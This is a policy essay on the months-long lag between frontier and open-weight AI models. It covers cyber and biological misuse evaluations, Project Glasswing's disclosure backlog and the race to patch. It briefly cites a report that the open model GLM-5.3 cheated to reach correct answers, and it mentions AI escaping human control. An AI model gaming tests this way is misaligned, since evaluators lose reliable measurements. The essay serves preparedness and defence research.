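Rich countries also waste time. After a severe flood in 1966, Venice took until 1998 to build support for a barrier, and work began only in 2003. Builders in St Petersburg started a barrier in 1978 and finished it in 2011, with a ten-year interruption. Both cities could wait that long only because the sea was rising slowly. A flood can speed up decisions, but only after residents have suffered the damage. In New York, a programme to buy out homes on Staten Island accelerated after Hurricane Sandy.

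If the sea rose much faster, money and good institutions would still help but might not be enough. An earlier European project examined a rise of five metres by 2130 and concluded that the Netherlands could technically keep its territory, but that its political and social processes might be too slow to do so. The IPCC's *Cross-Chapter Paper 2*, on coastal settlements, concludes with medium confidence that rapid ice loss would require adaptation much faster and on a much greater scale than anyone has achieved. Climate policy therefore has a record of adapting to slow change, where success has depended largely on money and institutions, but no comparable record for a rise as fast as the one in the Dutch scenarios.

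## The gap between frontier and open models as time to adapt

The Thames and Dutch planners get their warning from tide gauges and ice sheets. People worried about AI misuse can get theirs from frontier models. When a frontier model gains a dangerous skill, some months usually pass before anyone can download a model that has it. In 2025, Toner proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society use this period, the adaptation buffer, to prepare. Most measurements from 2026 put the gap at two to seven months, so it matters a great deal whether people start preparing before the buffer begins.

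### Frontier targets and fixed capabilities

Toner's argument rests on two cost trends. Training the best model of the day costs more every year, but once a developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly as training methods and chips improve. As a hypothetical example, if a capability costs $100 million to train at first and the cost falls by two-thirds a year, a second developer could match it for about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four. If any developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it.

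A policy with a frontier target applies to whichever models are the most advanced at the time. For example, a government tracking how fast AI is progressing has to watch only the few companies that own the largest computing clusters. A policy with a fixed-capability target applies to a set level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. That skill stays just as dangerous when better models appear, so the government would have to keep restricting it as more people became able to afford it.

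Toner illustrates the problem with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors start by tracking enrichment plants but eventually have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. For the same reason, she thinks export controls on chips can limit who builds a giant cluster but can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

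By her estimate, a task that needs a world-class cluster today will often run on a good gaming chip in a couple of years. The research group Epoch AI found an even shorter delay in August 2025. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

### When the buffer opens and closes

The buffer can open before the dangerous model exists. It opens when experts can clearly forecast that a capability is coming, and it closes when the capability is widely available:

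adaptation buffer = time from forecast to first model + time from first model to wide availability.

The gap between frontier and open models gives society time to prepare for misuse by people who have no access to frontier models. Toner would use that time for large projects. For cyber attacks, she suggests teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect, helping them rework their security, building the best new models into common defensive software, and planning for recovery from a major attack. Much of this work doesn't require AI.

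Toner would also lengthen the buffer by using better forecasting to start it sooner and limited delays to wide release to end it later. For forecasting, she welcomes the trials in which companies test how much their models help people make biological weapons. She supports the current pattern, in which the newest models stay private and open equivalents follow after months or years, but she objects to policies that try to stop the spread permanently.

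The Chinese developer Z.ai briefly delayed the open release of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Two weeks could be enough to fix an urgent flaw but makes little difference to a project that takes a year. A delay also works only if every developer at that level joins in, because the first open release ends the extra time for everyone.

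### How long the gap is

Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since a closed model first did as well as the current best open-weight model. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap for hacking skills alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI.

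| Source | Skills | Period or models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Cyber | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
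| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Raschka's figure is for a single day, and the lag depends on how recently a good open model came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model followed, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Other flagship open models on his list were 71 to 175 days behind at launch, with no steady trend.

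AISI found that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed since 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. Barry's later figure comes from a different index, so it doesn't show whether the gap has continued to narrow.

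The open models were also cheaper to use. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

The true gap may be longer than these figures suggest. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if the closed model isn't significantly better, and a stricter test would raise its estimate from four months to six. Developers of open models may also tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, though faulty hosting of the open models may explain some of the difference. Closed developers may also have better models that they haven't released. AISI's figures, however, may slightly overstate the gap, because it made no special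 effort to get the best performance from the open models.

The gap also depends on which skill an attacker needs. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The model had exceptional hacking skills, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. When Anthropic tested both models on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 had almost closed the gap, producing a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

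GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. It completed three of the 13 multi-stage scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but that it followed a progression that began in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

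A test by the evaluation company Vals, reported in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, found a similar pattern. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder break-in, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

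### Exponential growth and the decision point

The Thames calculation assumed a steady rise. AI capability, as far as anyone can measure it, grows by repeated doubling. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, put the doubling time of the time horizon at about seven months over 2019–2025, and several estimates from 2026 put the recent figure at about four. If growth continues at a constant rate,

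level at the decision point = dangerous level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

At the faster rate of one doubling every four months, a measure that takes 24 months spans six doublings. To finish it before models reach the dangerous level, society has to start when they are at 1/64 of that level.

| Lead time of the measure | Start at this share of the dangerous level, 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling |
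|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 55% | 35% |
| 12 months | 30% | 13% |
| 24 months | 9% (about 1/11) | 1.6% (1/64) |
| 60 months | 0.3% (about 1/380) | 0.003% (about 1/33,000) |

In the Thames example, doubling the rate of sea level rise moved the decision point from 80% of the threshold to 60%. For a 24-month measure against AI misuse, a somewhat smaller acceleration moves the decision point from 9% of the threshold to 1.6%.

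Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, the 24-month measure has to start when they can handle tasks of two and a half hours. Nobody could demonstrate a month-long attack with such a model, so the government would have to spend the money based on an extrapolation.

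If the danger comes from open-weight models, these levels apply to the best open model. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of four months, the best closed model is one doubling ahead, so the decision is due when it reaches 1/32 of the dangerous level. Tracking the best closed model makes the danger easier to foresee, but it doesn't change the date by which work must start.

An error in the doubling time can make a safety measure many months late. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Planners who trusted the older figure would expect three doublings in 24 months, so they would start a 24-month measure when models reached 1/8 of the dangerous level. At the newer rate, models would reach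 that level in about 14 months, ten months before the measure was ready. An error in the dangerous level does less damage. If models become dangerous at half the level planners expected, the danger arrives one doubling early. At the newer rate that is 4.7 months, which is still enough to use up the average open-weight lag of four months.

All this assumes that danger rises with the time horizon, and there are good reasons to doubt it:

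- The usual time horizon assumes a 50% success rate, and an attacker who can retry cheaply needs far less. GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 12% of its attempts on Chrome, which could be plenty at a few dollars an attempt.
- Real networks have staff and software that respond to intruders. AISI's simulated ones don't, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company.
- Harm may depend on one difficult step. If a model always stalls halfway through an attack, improvement elsewhere does no damage until it gets past that point, and then the danger rises suddenly.
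- METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the 160-hour threshold in the example is far beyond that.

The table is therefore better at showing how early long projects must start than at dating any particular danger.

### When capability jumps

Capability doesn't always grow at a constant rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better on cyber tasks than either of AISI's doubling trends predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

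Scores rose more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. On the foundation's like-for-like scoring, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. Anyone who concluded from the March result that this kind of problem-solving was years away would have had less than six months to adjust.

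A sudden jump in AI capability removes the time to prepare between a clear forecast and the first capable model. Weaker models give some warning when capability rises smoothly, but after a jump the capable model itself may be the first clear evidence. That leaves only the months before open models catch up. If work then starts on a measure that takes 24 months to put in place, and open models catch up after four, there will be 20 months without protection.

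However, benchmark scores can exaggerate jumps in capability. If a puzzle requires several steps and a model gets no credit until it completes nearly all of them, steady progress on the steps will look like a sudden leap in the score. Forecasters might be able to predict the leap by measuring the steps separately. To do this for misuse, they would have to know in advance which steps matter.

Toner describes a worse case, in which a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with almost no delay before the capability is widely available. GLM-5.3 shows that this is plausible. According to Z.ai, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Z.ai is an experienced developer with large resources, so this doesn't prove that a criminal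 group could do the same. But an estimate of the time to adapt may be too long if it is based only on what a model can do at release.

### What to do with a buffer of months

The case for restricting advanced AI starts from premises that Toner mostly accepts. Advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, some people would try, and society can't yet reliably stop them. Since one attack could kill thousands or millions, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang concluded in 2025 that governments should keep such models away from malicious actors. Toner describes their nonproliferation strategy as tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models.

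Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draw the opposite conclusion from the short gap. They argue that if nonproliferation can gain only a few months, resilience is the urgent priority. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so a government that wanted more time would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones. They also consider restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had built other defences. They don't oppose every restriction, and accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time.

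Kapoor and Narayanan's history of computer security supports their argument up to a point. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage on the early internet, and people responded with better software, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting who could own a computer. Automated tools for finding flaws also came to be used mainly for defense, although anyone could download them. But this adaptation was reactive, as it was with road safety. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that for a time teenagers could take down major websites.

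The gap of a few months that they cite is also weak evidence about what restriction could achieve. That gap exists without a strict nonproliferation regime, and mostly reflects how quickly other developers catch up and choose to publish. A strict regime might well produce a longer gap. The main disagreement is about whether the extra time would be worth the surveillance and lost access. Toner's point about falling costs implies that the regime would also become harder to enforce each year.

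A short gap also makes resilience harder. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old computers can't do it in a four-month gap. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say the US government is bad at the work resilience needs, such as passing laws and funding and coordinating many agencies. They suspect this makes restriction look attractive, since a president can order it alone. So resilience may be the better policy but still arrive too late, much as coastal adaptation has lagged in countries that had decades of notice.

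Attackers can adapt without waiting for a budget. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, replies that open models also help defenders, and that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

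Evidence from October 2026 fits both views. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which it might manage within a buffer of months. The same month, a wave of critical vulnerabilities was disclosed, which some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders was a sign that the system was working, since more people were now repairing software. Disclosures alone can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because a flaw counts the same whether a defender or an attacker found it first.

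The two camps may disagree less than they appear to. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two while defenders prepare, which she could accept. But the average lag is four months, so even that would require making the gap three to six times as long. She also concedes that her own strategy could fail. If several new kinds of misuse emerged within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She does not claim that a buffer would protect against AI systems that escape human control.

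## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders early access to a cyber-capable model

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came close to Toner's proposal. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access first to organisations that write or run critical software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable model. They found flaws very quickly, but repairs took much longer. Within weeks, another developer's model had matched Mythos Preview in a simulated attack.

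### Who got the model, and when

The scheme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, among them a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

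Anthropic didn't expect defenders to finish the work during their head start. It wrote that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years" and that AI would probably advance substantially within a few months.

On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to about 200 participants. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

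The same post says that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber skills. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone with those skills blocked. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also released a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

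The block also stopped ordinary defenders from using the model for work that attackers also do, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic eased the block in two steps. On 21 August, it began letting companies on its enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. These companies receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model other instructions, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). On 6 October, it opened three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

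Defenders' access also depends on governments. According to a notice on Anthropic's website, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A hospital that relies on a model hosted by one company could lose access because of an order unrelated to the hospital.

### How long the head start lasted

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI later used the same test for open models. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May a newer version had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10.

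Ten attempts are enough to show that a second developer had a model that could complete the attack, though too few to say much about the difference between three successes and six. AISI had published this result by 22 May, 45 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Event | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|
| AISI had reported GPT-5.5 finishing the simulated attack | 45 at most |
| Anthropic released Fable 5 with cyber work blocked | 63 |
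| The usual 90-day secrecy period ended for a flaw found on launch day | 90 |
| Anthropic's enterprise customers could scan their code with Mythos 5 | 136 |
| Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 | Under 5 months |

The third row refers to the software industry's convention for disclosing flaws. Someone who finds a flaw normally keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch (a software update that repairs the flaw) if one appears sooner. This gives developers time to write the patch and users time to install it. A rival matched Mythos Preview on AISI's test in half the time the industry normally allows for a single flaw.

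Anthropic could delay access to its own model, but it couldn't stop other developers from reaching the same level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working without supervision. A developer that only wants a better programming assistant may therefore also produce a model that is better at hacking.

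Even after GPT-5.5's result, not every criminal had such a tool. Against attackers who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, defenders' head start lasted a little under five months, until an open model came close. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. One company matching it early doesn't refute that forecast, though a single suitable model is enough for an attacker.

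Some people doubt that there was much danger to prepare for. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* reports the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about the longer term, because attackers also need time to learn new tools. AISI's tests are also inconclusive, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the tests did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

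Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the programme gave defenders no head start, since attackers could already have used an equally good model. The tests of whole attacks are evidence against his view, at least for April, when no other model had finished AISI's simulation. But finding a flaw and carrying out a long attack are different skills, and he may be closer to the truth about finding flaws.

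### A forecast that slipped twice

AISI had been tracking cyber skills since 2023 and was surprised only by how fast they improved. In February 2026 it had already cut its estimate of their doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, measured at an 80% success rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The older estimate implies that task length grows by a factor of about 1.7 over six months, and the February estimate implies about 2.4. Both would have been too low by May, so a planner who had used either trend to schedule a decision point would have reached it late.

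Nobody can say exactly how late, because the test is almost too easy for the new models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The Thames planners would have a similar problem if high water covered their tide gauge, because they would know little more than that the river had risen past the top.

AISI also limits how much text a model can process during each task to keep results comparable over the years. It accepts that this understates what recent models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

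Updates to an existing model can also make a forecast out of date. The April version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. A government that tests each model only once, before release, would have missed that improvement.

AISI's figures are uncertain in the other direction too. It timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. But leaving out any single model would have kept the February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the shorter doubling time doesn't depend on one unusual result.

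### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's update published that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

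Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. When the model finds a possible flaw, in most cases an outside security firm is meant to check that it is real. Anthropic then tells the maintainers, who write and publish a patch. Finally, everyone who uses the software has to install the patch.

Most of the flaws have not moved past the early stages of this process. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May totals, and the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November totals.

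| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

Over these 23 weeks, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and published about 23 patches a week, and the backlog tripled. If Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws on 2 November and maintainers had kept working at the same rate, they would have needed almost four years to clear the backlog.

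The backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller than this suggests. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers publish without announcing them. It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw is too minor to fix. But none of this explains the growth in the backlog, and no one had yet looked at about 30,000 other possible flaws.

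Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, according to the May update, which is well within even the shortest estimate of the head start. However, that average covers only completed repairs, so it leaves out the slow ones. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then had a patch. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

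Companies that own their code can move much faster. Anthropic says its business customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Their own staff could fix the flaws without reporting them to volunteers and waiting for a reply. So the lead time for a repair depends heavily on who is responsible for the code and whether anyone pays them to maintain it, much as a coastal town's readiness depends on its budget. Defenders also appear able to do much of this work without access to a restricted model.

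In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for writing patches, the slower part of the process. The credits pay for use of the model, but the scarce resource is the time of people who understand the code.

The best outside assessment of the programme comes from a company that sells information about software flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger almost five months into the programme. He found 202 completed fixes but couldn't reconcile that figure with the 421 on Anthropic's dashboard. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

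Garrity still thinks AI tools are very useful for finding flaws, but his figures show that the early headlines overstated how many of the flaws were serious. The outside firms working for Anthropic had reached a similar result in May. They confirmed over 90% of the flaws they checked as real, but only 62% as serious.

The 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own products are harder to check. Anthropic gave few details, saying attackers could use them before the flaws were fixed. Schneier objects that Anthropic is in effect asking the public to trust it. However, Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms in May so that partners could publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

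### Why a published patch starts another race

A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The computer scientist Ward (2026) writes in *A cyber-storm watch went out last month, and almost nobody reported it* that this used to take an intelligence service or an elite hacking group, but AI can now do it. Releasing a patch therefore shortens the time slow users have before attackers can exploit the flaw.

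Ward reports that a researcher working with an OpenAI model found two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language is known. The flaws had existed since at least 2012 and let an attacker take over a web server. PHP's maintainers published a patch on 21 October 2026, but attacks had already begun. The security firm Qualys counted 167 million copies of PHP on its customers' systems, and about one in a thousand had the update twelve hours after the news broke.

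Twelve hours is very early, and the figure doesn't show how many were safe a week later. Some governments didn't wait. Finland took government websites offline, and British and American security agencies urged organisations to disconnect anything they couldn't repair at once. Disconnecting a website is quick, but a hospital can't keep its patient records offline for long.

Patches can also be slow to reach users. Linux developers fixed a serious network flaw on 5 October, but by 2 November Ubuntu, one of the most widely used versions of Linux for servers, still hadn't shipped the fix. Anthropic had meanwhile announced that Claude could write a working attack. Large companies can also be slow to install a patch once it is available. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax left one uninstalled for two months, and attackers stole the personal data of 147 million Americans.

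Attackers are exploiting newly published flaws sooner. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Attacks come much faster once someone publishes a working example. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks that use such examples happen within 48 hours of the example's publication.

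An organisation that takes 100 days to install updates would have been 20 days ahead of the median attacker in 2025 but 20 days behind in early 2026, because attackers had become faster.

Defenders can shorten their lead time by skipping some of the testing, but testing helps prevent failures. In November 2026, Microsoft's office software, American air traffic, several banks and an internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) all failed within six days. Most of the failures happened while someone was changing or repairing a system. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that banks and the NSA told Congress hurried patches had caused the failures.

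The public evidence is weaker than that headline suggests. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that only the NSA failure had an explicit public link to a flaw discovered with AI. Microsoft traced its own failure to a bug in a July update and denied any connection with AI. Even if only one of the failures came from a rushed repair, it shows a limit on how much organisations can speed up patching, because a bank that installs every patch on the first day will eventually install one that stops its payments.

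### Whether earlier bug-finding tools are a good guide

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite automatic bug-finding tools as a precedent. These tools find flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would reach each part of the code. Anyone could download the tools, but they mainly helped defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan note that defenders funded most of the development and had better access to the systems under test.

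The comparison works well for finding flaws. Mozilla, Microsoft and the other software makers can search their own code and fix flaws before they release it, so attackers can't exploit them. Anthropic expects defenders to have this advantage in the long run, but it is most worried about the period before then, when people discover flaws quickly and repair them slowly.

One of Anthropic's examples suggests that language models add more than a little to older tools. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automatic tests had run five million times without detecting it. Newer models can also write attacks that exploit such flaws, so delays in installing patches are more dangerous than when tools only found bugs.

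A recount of public records found that published flaws more than doubled, from 39,638 in January to October 2025 to 89,849 in the same months of 2026. But Lichtenberg reports that the number needing urgent repair, because attackers are using them or probably will, has hardly grown. The records don't show which flaws AI found, and they omit flaws that nobody has reported. So far, they fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view better than they fit a general collapse.

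Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they call Project Glasswing important but insufficient on its own. Most of these organisations don't write the software they depend on. They have to learn that a patch exists, test it and install it without interrupting their work, and a better tool for finding flaws doesn't do any of this for them. Anthropic's plan to build Mythos 5 into security products these organisations already use may help, if they have staff to act on the warnings.

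Kapoor and Narayanan want public investment to fill this gap, including AI-assisted security tests for organisations that can't afford their own. But the US federal cybersecurity agency has lost over 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, and in spring 2026, around the time Project Glasswing began, the administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million, according to Mother Jones. Congress could restore the money in one budget, but the agency would still have to hire and train replacements for the staff who left.

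## Biological misuse: defences that take years to build

Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, but most defences against a biological attack take much longer to build. AI developers have warned since 2025 that their models might help people without expert training make biological weapons. The main new American safeguard, a rule on screening orders for synthetic DNA, takes full effect in October 2027 and covers only part of the market.

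### When the warning came

In 2025 Toner considered the adaptation buffer already open for models that would help novices create known pathogens, because experts could clearly foresee that capability. She cited an OpenAI document that described the company's models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its new ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability. It called the rating a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

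Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop, so the company asks whether a model could substitute for experts. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

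Treating a model as passing CB-1 does not mean it has been shown to pass. Anthropic (2026) says in its public model summaries that it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, and that it applies the safeguards conservatively. A government planning for biological misuse therefore has to rely largely on a company's cautious judgement, whereas the Thames planners could measure the water level with a tide gauge.

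By October 2026 Anthropic was also treating Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model, as meeting CB-1. This fits Toner's point that a fixed capability soon becomes cheap, though Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku's biological skills. Open-weight models may have reached the same level. If they gain biological skills after the average lag of three to four months, open equivalents of the model OpenAI rated in July 2025 have existed since late 2025, and the buffer for known weapons may already have ended. The lag could be longer in biology, as it is in hacking.

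There is less agreement about how close the danger from new weapons is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, from June 2026, called the company's decision on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Expert testers later found that Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 still produced few new ideas. Opus 5.5 also sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and it made errors that users from other fields didn't notice.

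MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, points out that such decisions depend heavily on tests run by people. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company also revised its threshold for new weapons in 2026. When the Thames plan changed, the dates moved but the required heights stayed the same. If the threshold itself changes, outsiders will find it harder to judge how much time is left.

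### What a laboratory trial found

A model can answer hard questions about biology without being much use to a beginner in the laboratory. To test this, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only internet access.

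Participants worked without human help for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome.

A difference of one person shows almost nothing. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed with the internet and 40% with AI. So few succeeded in either group that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

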